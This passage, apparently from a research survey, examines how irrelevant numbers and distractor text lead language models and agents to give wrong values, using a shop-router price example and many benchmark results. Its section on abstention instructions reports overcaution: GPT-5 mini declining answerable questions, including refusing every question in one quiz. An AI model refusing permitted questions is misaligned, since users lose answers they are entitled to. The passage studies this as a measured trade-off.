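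The table gives scores under the standard prompt and then with the added instruction, averaged over all the lengths and positions tested.

| Model | Extraction | Inference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4% → 98.0% | 98.5% → 98.9% | 86.5% → 87.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.4% → 90.3% | 95.8% → 92.1% | 74.1% → 89.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% → 78.8% | 58.5% → 58.0% | 83.2% → 82.4% |
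| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.4% → 98.7% | 93.6% → 94.0% | 86.7% → 91.2% |

The instruction barely helped Gemini and Claude, and it helped DeepSeek a little with almost no downside. GPT-5 mini changed the most, inventing far fewer answers but also missing more facts that were in the text, which Ebrahimzadeh and Salili attribute to needless refusals. They call this drawback the "safety tax".

The instruction reduced accuracy more as the text got longer. When the story filled GPT-5 mini's whole context of 272,000 tokens, the instruction raised faithfulness from 73% to 90% but lowered extraction from 89% to 72% and inference from 88% to 68%. For simple lookups at this length, it prevents 17 invented answers per 100 questions without an answer and loses 17 correct answers per 100 questions with one. If both errors are equally harmful, the instruction is worth using only when at least half of the values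 are missing. If an invented answer does three times as much harm as a refusal, it is worth using when at least a quarter are missing.

A high faithfulness score can be misleading by itself, because a model that refuses every question gets 100%. GPT-5 mini refused every question in one full-length quiz, where the facts were clustered around the middle of the story. It scored 100% for faithfulness and 0% for extraction, even under the standard prompt. We can't tell from a single quiz how often this happens.

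The added instruction also combines two changes. It gives the model a phrase to use when abstaining, which the standard prompt lacks, and it strongly forbids guessing. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili suspect that milder wording would lose fewer correct answers but allow more invented ones, though they didn't test this.

Smaller experiments have found a similar trade-off. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), which used only 50 questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were instructed to abstain. Both declined every question they should have, but each also declined 10% of the answerable ones. Ming and colleagues found that a related instruction, to reply "conflict" if the sources disagreed, lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average accuracy on ordinary passages from 90% to 85%.

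### Accuracy and coverage

Once the model has answered, a system can also decide whether to show the answer. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. If the system withholds the 40 least certain answers, and 10 of those were right, coverage falls to 60% while selective accuracy rises from 60% to 83%. The user sees 10 wrong answers instead of 40, but loses 10 right ones.

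The value of this trade depends on how well the system can tell which answers are doubtful. Joren and colleagues used a simple statistical formula to combine the model's own confidence estimate with a second model's judgment of whether the context was sufficient. The system withheld an answer when the resulting risk score exceeded a chosen level.

The combination raised selective accuracy by up to about 10 percentage points compared with confidence alone. The gain was largest for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA when it answered only its safest questions, but the same model gained nothing on MuSiQue, another question set. Withholding every answer with an insufficient context would have discarded the many correct answers that models gave from memory, so the researchers didn't do this. That stricter rule may well be better for questions about a shop's prices.

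Training models to abstain has worked less predictably. Joren and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 2,000 questions, including 400 with insufficient context whose answers they had replaced with "I don't know". On MuSiQue, the model then abstained on 2.2% of questions, down from 11.8%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The 1,600 other examples apparently influenced the model more than the 400 that taught it to decline.

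Zhang and colleagues had more success by training on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable examples and using reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own answers instead of giving it answers to imitate. They rewarded Llama-3.1-8B for abstaining when the fact was missing and penalised it for abstaining when the fact was there. On questions that needed several facts, over-answering fell from 56.6% to 18.1%, while over-abstention rose from 6.5% to 10.6%. Training only on answerable questions made the model answer everything, and training only on unanswerable ones left it with no correct answers.

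Each question also had to appear both with and without its answer. When the team drew the answerable examples from questions that need several facts and the unanswerable ones from questions that need only one, the model learned to recognise the type of question. It then declined 62% of the single-fact questions whose answers were in the context. Similarly, a shop that trained its assistant to abstain only on router pages and answer only on other product pages might teach it to decline questions about router prices even when the page lists them.

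## Irrelevant numbers in multi-step reasoning and agents

Many questions about prices need arithmetic as well as a lookup, such as what five routers cost or which of two subscriptions is cheaper over three years. A model usually answers these in steps, and an irrelevant number can enter the calculation at any step.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, give a simple example. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does Oliver have? The size of the fruit makes no difference, so the answer is

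44 + 58 + (2 × 44) = 190

Two models from 2024, o1-mini and Llama 3 8B, subtracted the five small kiwis:

44 + 58 + (2 × 44 − 5) = 185

Both models read every number and did the arithmetic correctly. Their only mistake was including the five in the calculation. This is the same kind of error as answering $160 for the router after subtracting one price from another, but 185 is harder to catch because it is close to the right answer.

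### Tests with one irrelevant fact

Researchers first measured this error in models that are now very old. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 easy problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of school word problems, and added one irrelevant sentence to each. They varied the sentence's topic, the people it named and the size of its number, which produced 58,052 problems, named GSM-IC for "irrelevant context".

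When asked to reason step by step, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of a sample of versions with an irrelevant sentence added. It got every sampled version right for only 6% of the original problems. Accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when it was on another topic. The size of the number in the added sentence mattered less, with accuracy at 70.2% when it was similar in size to the other numbers and 74.6% when it was very different.

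Adding the instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8% and did little or no harm on ordinary problems. Taking the most common of 20 answers worked better, raising accuracy to 88.1%.

The irrelevant sentence could cause an error even when the model left its number out of the calculation. In one problem, Maria uses an $8 bar of soap every two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The model solved this correctly without the added sentence, which says that Maria's neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. With the sentence included and a prompt to break the problem into parts, the model used the ten and answered $960. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, it left out the ten but multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96.

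Mirzadeh and colleagues made a harder test in 2024, with irrelevant facts that sound more relevant. They named it GSM-NoOp because the added fact requires no operation. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%, and Llama 3 8B's from 74.6% to 18.6%. Showing the model eight solved versions of the same problem, all without the irrelevant fact, made little difference for several models but helped some weaker ones a lot.

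One of these problems resembles the example of the router's old price. Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and some paper for $19. The question is how much Liam should pay now, assuming that prices were 10% lower last year. The right total is $291. The o1-preview model took 10% off each price and answered $261.90, which is what the items would have cost last year.

The fall in accuracy partly reflects reasonable guesses about what to calculate, though this doesn't explain the mistake in the kiwi problem. In the problem about last year's prices, the word "assuming" makes those prices sound like a condition of the question, and school problems rarely include an unnecessary number. A person in a hurry might also take off the 10%.

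### The wrong plan comes before the wrong number

Mirzadeh and colleagues took their results as evidence that models match problems to familiar patterns instead of reasoning. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) found a more orderly process inside Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. At the position where the model is about to answer, names and other story details have faded by layer 22. The model has formed a plan of operations by layer 36, fills in the numbers around layer 40, and has computed the answer by layer 80.

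Evidence for the planning stage comes from pairs of problems in which one needs an extra step. Qu and Gomes gave the model the longer problem with a worked solution that left out that step, then copied in the model's internal state from the shorter problem, one layer at a time. If the copied state already contained the shorter plan, the model should answer from the incomplete solution without adding the missing step. On a scale where 1 is the full effect, this tendency rose from 0.08 at layer 30 to 0.88 at layer 36.

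When the team added irrelevant facts, the failure began in this planning stage. Some attention heads that read the irrelevant clause pushed the model toward the wrong plan, and others pushed it away. Strengthening the second group by a fixed factor corrected about half of the failures. Switching off either group made accuracy collapse on problems the model normally solves, so the harmful heads can't simply be removed.

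In the kiwi problem, this would mean that the model first decides to subtract something and then fills in the five. By contrast, contextual entrainment makes a number more likely merely because it appears in the context. Qu and Gomes also wrote control problems that contain the same numbers in neutral descriptions, and these are less distracting.

The wording around a number on a shop page may therefore matter more than the number itself. If the router's page says "$199, save $50", a model might answer $149, even though $199 already includes the saving, because the word "save" suggests a subtraction, whereas "1,204 reviews" doesn't suggest any operation. Mirzadeh and colleagues similarly found that models treated a mention of a discount as an instruction to multiply, whatever the context.

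### More distractors and longer calculations

GSM-IC and GSM-NoOp add a single irrelevant fact, while a web page may contain dozens. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a test with a controllable number of irrelevant facts. Each problem starts as a graph. The nodes are quantities, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. A program picks out the path that leads to the answer, then adds distractor nodes off that path.

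In a simplified version of their example, the arts campus has 3 supermarkets, the science park has one more Zion Market than that, and the arts campus has four times as many meat markets as there are Zion Markets. To find the number of meat markets, the model should follow the path

3 → 3 + 1 = 4 → 4 × 4 = 16

Two further sentences say that the engineering campus has 4 supermarkets and that the number of seafood shops is the sum of the other three quantities on the path. Both are true and neither is needed. The seafood sentence is the more tempting because it refers to quantities that the model does need. (To keep the numbers small, the test uses only the remainder after division by 5, so the expected answer is 1 instead of 16.)

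Because a program generates each problem, it can also check each step of the solution. A solution counts as correct only if every equation is right and uses quantities the model has already worked out. Yang and colleagues tested six models on 100 problems for each combination of length and number of distractors. On five-step problems, increasing the distractors from 1 to 15 lowered Grok-3-Beta's score from 43% to 19% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%.

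These scores make the models look worse than they would to a user who sees only the final answer, because a model can lose all credit for one faulty line and still reach the right number. The share of correct final answers also fell as distractors increased, but it stayed relatively high.

Distractors did more damage in longer calculations. Yang and colleagues describe the error rate with a power law,

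error rate ∝ m^δ

where m is the number of distractors and a larger δ means that errors grow faster. For Grok-3-Beta, they put δ at 0.11 for two steps and 0.49 for five. The larger value can't describe the whole range. It implies that going from 1 to 15 distractors multiplies the error rate by nearly 4, but the rate started at 57% and rose to 81%. Those two figures give a δ of about 0.13. The direction of the finding is more reliable than the formula.

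Distractors also caused arithmetic mistakes in solutions that followed the right path. Yang and colleagues trained a small Llama model only on problems without distractors. On problems with distractors, it found the right path 41.3% of the time and got both the path and the arithmetic right 35.9% of the time. A version trained on problems with distractors found the right path 74.7% of the time and got both right 73.2% of the time.

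### What newer models do

GSM-IC no longer seems a serious challenge. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on GSM-IC's hardest kinds of distractor. All three stayed highly accurate whether they reasoned briefly or at length.

The published results for GSM-NoOp and GSM-DC come from older models. The leading models of 2026 are much better at mathematics and would probably solve the kiwi problem easily, but they may still fail when a problem is presented unusually. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tests 2026 models on problems from the American AIME competition, each presented in 13 altered forms. Scores fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus. The alterations change how a problem is written without adding stray numbers, so these figures don't measure wrong-value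 errors. They do show that models of similar strength can differ greatly in how much an unusual presentation affects them.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Reasoning at length before answering usually improves accuracy, but while it gives a model more chances to notice that a number is irrelevant, it also gives it more chances to find a reason to use it.

Gema and colleagues tested this with questions that need almost no reasoning and always have the answer 2. A typical question begins "You have an apple and an orange", continues with one to five distracting sentences about probabilities and other quantities, and ends by asking how many fruits you have.

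Most models were nearly perfect when they reasoned little or not at all. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from almost 100% to between 85% and 90%. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell by a few percentage points at most, perhaps partly because it wrote less.

Longer reasoning may not have caused the fall in DeepSeek R1's accuracy. The researchers let the model choose how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. This rules out differences between questions as an explanation, but a model that has already become confused may write more as a result. When the researchers set the length through the prompt, R1's accuracy showed no such fall.

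The evidence is stronger for Claude Opus 4, because its accuracy fell in both set-ups. Accuracy also fell when the model was allowed to leave some of its reasoning allowance unused, so the drop probably wasn't due only to instructions to use the entire allowance, which might push the model to invent work.

In their written reasoning, models often considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractors and tried to use every piece of information in the question, which may help explain the errors. This habit works for most school problems, where every number is needed, but it works badly on a shop page, where some numbers are irrelevant.

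The effect depends on the kind of distractor. Sentences about philosophy or cognitive biases lowered accuracy by about two points at most, even with long reasoning. Code snippets that suggested other ways to count lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy to about 80%. When the prompt set the reasoning length, o3 became more accurate with the code distractors as it reasoned for longer. More reasoning does not consistently make wrong-value errors more or less likely.

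In another task from the same research, models had to predict a student's grade, from 0 to 10, using details such as hours of study and sleep. In several cases, DeepSeek R1 gave the student's ID number as the grade. This is much like answering the router question with the firmware version, because the reasoning model returned the wrong kind of number. Gema and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

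### NoisyBench

Word problems are a narrow test. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added distractors to 11 existing datasets and called the result NoisyBench. They also compared ways of training models to resist the distractors. The datasets fall into four groups:

- Questions about documents: SealQA, MultihopRAG and MuSiQue.
- Reasoning: BBEH-Mini, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, which cover puzzles, competition mathematics and graduate-level science.
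- Alignment: two sets of questions about an AI's self-awareness and survival instinct, and BBQ, which tests for social bias.
- Tool use: customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, from TauBench.

Each model answered the same 2,766 examples in four settings: no distractor, a random document, a random earlier conversation, and a hard distractor. A language model wrote each hard distractor after seeing the question, and the researchers filtered out any that might help answer it.

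The table shows the average scores without distractors and with hard ones. The last column uses the same scores but takes an ordinary average.

| Model | No distractor | Hard distractor | Published fall | Fall in ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 48.0 | 38% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 45.6 | 35% | 26% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 72.4 | 47.6 | 34% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 50.2 | 30% | 21% |
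| Qwen3-30B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 40% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 32.7 | 44% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 6.3 | 81% | 45% |

The published averages are harmonic means. For n scores, the harmonic mean is

n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

A very low score has a very large reciprocal, so a single one can greatly reduce a harmonic mean. With hard distractors, the weakest model scored 0.8 on the shop tasks and between 8 and 61 on the other ten datasets. The score of 0.8 contributes 1.25 of the 1.74 in the denominator, which explains most of the difference between a fall of 81% and one of 45%.

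Even the smaller falls are large, but they don't measure how often a model gives an irrelevant number as its answer. The average includes questions about bias and survival instinct, which have no target value. A model also wrote each hard distractor for a particular question, so these distractors may well be more misleading than the text that happens to surround a price.

Distractors lowered the scores of the two best-scoring models much less on self-contained mathematics problems than on tasks that required using tools to serve a customer. On AIME, hard distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro from 87.7 to 83.2 and gpt-oss-120b from 93.0 to 90.0, though DeepSeek R1 fell from 76.0 to 41.4. On the shop tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74.8 to 25.2, and none of the seven models scored above 27. A random earlier conversation alone lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro to 40.0.

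Lee and colleagues also report that models reasoned for longer and answered less accurately when the distractor was more similar to the question. They conclude that longer reasoning often lowers accuracy when distractors are present. But similarity could cause both changes by itself, since a model has to reason more about a passage that looks relevant and is also more likely to rely on it. So this result doesn't show that shortening the reasoning would improve accuracy.

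### How agents pass on a wrong value

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a search engine, a browser or a calculator. Each tool's result becomes part of the context for the next step. If the agent takes the wrong value from one result, it can treat that value as correct in later steps.

Suppose someone asks an agent to buy as many routers as possible for $1,000. The agent reads the price, divides the budget by it and places the order.

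| | Current price | Old price | Extender's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price the agent reads | $199 | $249 | $89 |
| Routers it orders | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| Cost of the order at $199 each | $995 | $796 | $2,189 |

The division is right in every column, so checking it with a calculator wouldn't reveal the mistake. In the last column, a $110 error in the price leads to an overspend of $1,189. The error also becomes harder to trace. If the agent records only "order 11 routers", its notes won't show the $89 that caused the mistake.

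Long tasks give an agent many opportunities to go wrong. Suppose an agent misreads 3% of the values it needs, which is about the error rate of the shopping agents that used catalogue data. If each error were independent, a task with ten values would contain at least one error about 26% of the time:

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

With 30 values, the figure would be about 60%. This is only a rough guide to how quickly small error rates add up, because real errors are unlikely to be independent and an agent may correct some of them.

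Lee and colleagues tested reasoning models alone and as agents with tools that included document search and a calculator. The agents did better than the models alone when there were no distractors, but worse when there was a random document, a random conversation or a hard distractor.

The researchers suggest three reasons. Agents tend to treat tool output as reliable, an error from one step carries into later steps, and a confused agent may run more searches that return more irrelevant text. All three are plausible, and the router example illustrates the second. The comparison measures only the agents' overall performance, so it can't show how much each reason contributes.

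Ordinary web pages also contain clutter, such as advertisements and pop-ups. Some agents work from screenshots, which preserve the strikethrough on an old price but also show everything else on the screen. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which pop-ups, text laid over an image and unrelated pictures substantially lowered the accuracy of models that read images. These results measure general accuracy, not how often an agent takes a price from an advertisement.

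Agents can also use their tools to catch an error, as Google's coding agent did with the altered spreadsheet in Li's tests. The agent that orders 11 routers could catch its mistake at the checkout, but only if it compares the $2,189 total with the $1,000 budget before it pays.

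## How much distractors lower accuracy in question answering

Much of the research on distractors tests models on one fact at a time, such as a birthplace or a founding year. This is more like looking up a router's price than solving a word problem is. The results range from almost no effect to the loss of most correct answers, partly because the tests differ in the number of distractors, their position, their similarity to the question and the amount of text they add.

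In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added misleading sentences to passages from SQuAD, a reading test whose answers are phrases in Wikipedia paragraphs. The sentences resembled the questions but didn't answer them, and they roughly halved the average score of models at the time.

### Passages that resemble the question

In *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) asked four models questions such as where the basketball player Julius Erving was born, and recorded each model's answer from memory. They then showed the model a passage that didn't answer the question and offered three options: the model's earlier answer, a wrong answer suggested by the passage, and "I'm not sure". The table shows how often the models chose the wrong answer, with an example of each kind of passage for the Erving question.

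| Model | Someone else who lived in Baltimore | Facts about Erving, then facts about Baltimore | A story linking Erving to Baltimore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.2% | 8.5% | 15.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 10.0% | 22.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 5.3% | 5.9% | 10.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 72.2% | 85.1% | 83.5% |

The first kind of passage, which Wu and colleagues call "unrelated", still contains the kind of value the question asks for, but for a different person, much like the extender's $89. The three stronger models made the most errors when the passage tied the wrong value to the person in the question.

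Related passages also made GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to give an answer, sometimes the wrong city. It chose "I'm not sure" 72% of the time with the first kind of passage and 28% with the third. Since it had only three options, it must have kept its original answer in about 49% of cases with the third kind, up from 22% with the first.

### Random documents that seemed to help

Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Power of Noise* that random documents could improve a model's answers. When they added random documents to four that a search had returned, accuracy rose by up to 7 percentage points, a relative gain of 35% from a starting accuracy of about 20%. Text from Reddit also improved accuracy, and they tested sentences made of random words as well.

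*Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024) found smaller benefits with two newer models. Adding "illegal sentence noise" helped most, raising average accuracy by 3.32% for Llama 3 8B and 1.65% for Qwen2 7B.

The larger gains now seem to come mostly from how the original experiment was run. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) repeated it with two of the original models, Llama 2 7B and MPT, and got the same effect. But the prompt instructed the models to answer in at most five tokens, and the software cut off every answer after 15. A model that began "According to the documents provided, the answer to your question is" could run out of tokens before giving the answer. The experiment also gave Llama 2 its instructions as plain text, without the formatting meant for its chat version.

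Mazuryk and colleagues then allowed answers of up to 100 tokens, used the proper chat format and reworded the instructions. Accuracy without random documents improved, and the benefit of adding them disappeared for several newer models and became much weaker for Llama 3. Many of the original errors were truncated or malformed answers, so the random documents may have changed how the models phrased an answer more than how well they found it.

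### Similar and random documents of equal length

Adding an irrelevant page, such as one about last year's router, also makes the context longer, so a drop in accuracy could come from the page's topic or its length. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *MUDDLE*. They took 270 questions written by people about 85 long documents, such as financial reports and product manuals. They added two or four other documents to each one, either on a similar topic or chosen at random. They drew the random documents from those selected as similar for other questions, so documents in both groups ranged from 10 to 40 pages.

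| Context | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source document only | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| With 2 similar documents | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| With 2 random documents | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| With 4 similar documents | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |
| With 4 random documents | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |

Four similar documents lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 5.6 points, or about 15 of the 270 questions, while four random ones lowered it by 1.5 points, or about four questions. Across both context sizes, a gap this large between similar and random documents would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. Gemini's accuracy barely changed, and it was slightly higher with four similar documents than with four random ones.

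These effects are small for contexts that are mostly distractors. They are uncertain because Luo and colleagues ran each test once and the similar documents were slightly longer than the random ones. The models could reply "Not answerable", which counted as wrong, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from refusals rather than wrong values.

The wording of the right passage also matters. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models by hiding a sentence with the answer in a long text. Accuracy fell faster as the text grew when that sentence was less similar to the question in wording and meaning, although the better models could match the two in a short text. Chroma makes search software for AI systems, so it has some interest in showing that long contexts cause trouble. If the finding applies to shops, a model might find "Price: $199" more reliably than "Yours today for $199" on a very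 long page.

Chroma also varied the surrounding text. In a collection of essays, models found a sentence about information retrieval more easily than one about writing, which blended in with the essays. In a collection of research papers, the choice of sentence made almost no difference.

### Number of distractors

More distractors usually cause more errors, but a passage that supports the right answer can matter more than the number of distractors. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo one related distractor, it switched to the wrong answer 22.5% of the time, and with three, 27.4%. Adding a passage that supported its original answer cut those rates to 1.7% and 5.5%. The supporting passage helped Llama 2 7B less. Even with that passage, it switched 11.8% of the time with one distractor and 42.4% with three.

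Chroma tested distractors that resemble the competing prices on a shop page. One question asked for the best writing advice the author got from a college classmate, and the answer was to write every week. The distractors gave:

- the best advice from a college professor
- the worst advice from the classmate
- the best advice from a classmate in high school
- advice from the classmate that the author once thought was best, "but not anymore"

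The professor's advice is like the extender's $89, and the last distractor is like the old price of $249. One distractor lowered accuracy, and all four together lowered it further. Some distractors lowered accuracy more than others, and these differences grew as the text got longer.

When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to say that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models often gave a confident wrong one. Both count as failures in an accuracy score, but a shopper is much better off being told that the model couldn't find an answer.

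In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) measured how extra distractors affect a small model with 1.9 billion parameters. With only the gold passage, the model correctly answered 49.2% of a set of Google search questions. One distractor between the gold passage and the question lowered this to 44.7%, and four lowered it to 37.8%. The first distractor lowered accuracy by 4.5 points and the next three by an average of 2.3 each, which resembles the steep early drop that Gao and colleagues found in much longer contexts.

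### Position in the context

In the same experiments, the small model did best when the gold passage came immediately before the question and worst when it stood between distractors, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". Gu and colleagues found that moving the gold passage closer to the question helped only if no distractors remained between them.

Chroma placed its hidden sentence at eleven positions and found no notable difference in accuracy. Its models were much larger, and this test had no distractors written to compete with the answer. Either could explain why the results differ. On a shop page, the current price often has other amounts on both sides, so a test without distractors may be too easy to show whether position affects accuracy for prices.

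### Length without distractors

A long context can lower accuracy even when nothing in it competes with the answer. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, found that accuracy dropped even when the models could attend only to the relevant tokens. They found a similar drop when all the evidence came immediately before the question, so distance from the question can't fully explain the drop.

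This result doesn't fit the idea that distractors lower accuracy only by taking attention from the gold passage, because text that a model can't attend to takes no attention. Something else about a long input must also make the task harder, but the experiments don't identify it.

Du and colleagues got better results by asking the model to repeat the relevant evidence before solving the problem, which turns a long task into a short one. This improved GPT-4o's already high score on RULER, a test of long contexts, by up to 4%. In the router example, the method would help less if the model repeated the line with the old price.

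Longer context doesn't always lower accuracy much. In *MUDDLE*, adding four random documents roughly tripled the typical text length, from about 116,000 characters to 362,000, but GPT-5 mini's score fell by only 1.5 points.

### Right answers that irrelevant text overturns

Accuracy scores combine questions a model could never answer with questions it gets wrong only because of the context. To study the second group, Havaldar and Santus (2026), in *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, asked six models four-option questions about each of 2,135 public companies, first with no context and then with text about something else. They counted how many right answers became wrong.

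The paper's main text describes this context as a summary with irrelevant information added. According to its more detailed appendix, the context was the opening of another company's Wikipedia page, and one of the wrong options was the correct answer for that company. For example, a question about Apple's industry might come with a paragraph about Johnson & Johnson and include "Health Care" as an option.

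The table gives the share of right answers the models lost. Each range covers groups of stock markets, which the researchers sorted by how well the model did without context.

| Fact asked for | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding year | 0–2% | 0–17% | 64–80% | 39–76% |
| Industry | 0–4% | 0–9% | 14–35% | 27–57% |
| Headquarters | 0–6% | 0–19% | 27–69% | 29–49% |
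| Key people | 1–20% | 5–28% | 44–75% | 24–59% |

When distractors were added, GPT-5 almost always kept its answer about a founding year, while Claude Sonnet 4 lost most of its right answers. Both models came out in 2025, so their age can't explain the large difference. GPT-5 normally reasons before it answers, which may have helped. The paper doesn't report whether Claude did the same.

Some of these losses probably come from guessing. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, and if it guesses again, 75% of those right answers become wrong whatever the context contains. Llama 3.1 8B got only 24% to 35% of the founding years right without context, so guessing could explain most of its losses in that row.

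Guessing explains much less of Claude's result. In the group where Claude did best, it got about 76% of the founding years right without context. If it either knew the year or guessed at random, new guesses would make about 8% of its right answers wrong, but 64% became wrong. The models had no option to say they didn't know, so a Claude model that would normally decline had to choose a year.

GPT-5's resistance depended heavily on the company name in the paragraph. When Havaldar and Santus replaced the other company's name with the name of the company in the question, GPT-5 lost 59% to 68% of its right answers about founding years. Following such a paragraph is reasonable for a model that relies on its context. For a shop page, the comparison suggests that a strong model can ignore the extender's price when it appears with the extender's name, but may accept it if conversion attaches the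 router's name to that price.

### Stable averages and changing answers

*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that leading models resist irrelevant text. They put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words, such as "grfogdm", before questions from four standard tests. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any test, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1.

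Zhang and colleagues also checked what happened to each question. They asked it 20 times without the nonsense and 20 times with it, using ten different nonsense texts. If Δᵢ is the change in accuracy on question *i*, and there are N questions, then

average change = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N

instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

The vertical bars remove the minus signs, so gains and losses no longer cancel out. A third measure, worst-tail degradation, is the average loss on the tenth of questions with the largest losses.

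Suppose a shop tests its assistant on ten products, asking for each price 20 times. After the shop adds a banner to its pages, accuracy on the router falls from 100% to 60%, accuracy on the extender rises from 20% to 60%, and accuracy on the other eight products doesn't change. The average change is zero, even though shoppers who ask about the router now get a wrong answer two times in five. Instability is (40 + 40) / 10 = 8 points, and the loss on the worst tenth, which is just the router, is 40 points.

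Real models show the same pattern, though it is usually weaker. The next table gives results for MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The last two columns exclude the change that repeated sampling alone would produce.

| Model | Accuracy without nonsense | Average change | Instability | Loss on worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
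| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Distractors hardly affected accuracy on most questions. The 10% of questions with the largest gains and the 10% with the largest losses accounted for 88% of the total change. Average accuracy sometimes changed too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell by 5.9 points on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

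Distractors changed accuracy on different questions for each model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes in accuracy was zero, so a shop couldn't test another model to find out which questions its own assistant would get wrong more often. Accuracy was somewhat more likely to change on questions that a model already answered inconsistently, but this inconsistency didn't predict whether accuracy would rise or fall.

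The models in the table used little or no reasoning, so they look less steady than they often are in use. When Zhang and colleagues asked the older GPT-4.1 to think step by step, its accuracy loss on the worst tenth of MMLU-Pro fell from 19.7 points to 6.4. A low level of reasoning also made GPT-5.4 much steadier, but more reasoning didn't always help, and accuracy still fell sharply on some questions.

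These changes aren't necessarily wrong-value errors. In one example, GPT-5.4 correctly named Liverpool as the runner-up in a Champions League group, but answered Napoli after reading the nonsense. Napoli wasn't in the context, so the model didn't copy it from there. The questions also came without a gold passage, so the experiment tests how irrelevant text disturbs what a model knows or works out, not how it affects values the model has to read from the context, such as a router's current price.

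When the team tested GPT-5.4 with more natural text, including random web pages, a history of unrelated questions and answers caused the most instability. Such a history is closer to the context of an assistant that has already answered several questions about other products.

Average accuracy can also hide wrong-value errors because it usually counts a refusal and a wrong price as the same failure. If a shop asks its assistant for 1,000 prices, then adds an advertisement to every page and asks again, a drop in accuracy would not show whether the assistant gave more wrong prices or refused more often.

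| Answer | Without the advertisement | With the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Right price | 900 | 900 |
| "Not stated" | 80 | 30 |
| Wrong price | 20 | 70 |

The advertisement turned 30 right answers and 20 refusals into wrong prices, and another 30 refusals into answers that were right by luck. Accuracy is 90% with or without the advertisement, but the assistant gives more than three times as many wrong prices with it.

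### Why the estimates differ

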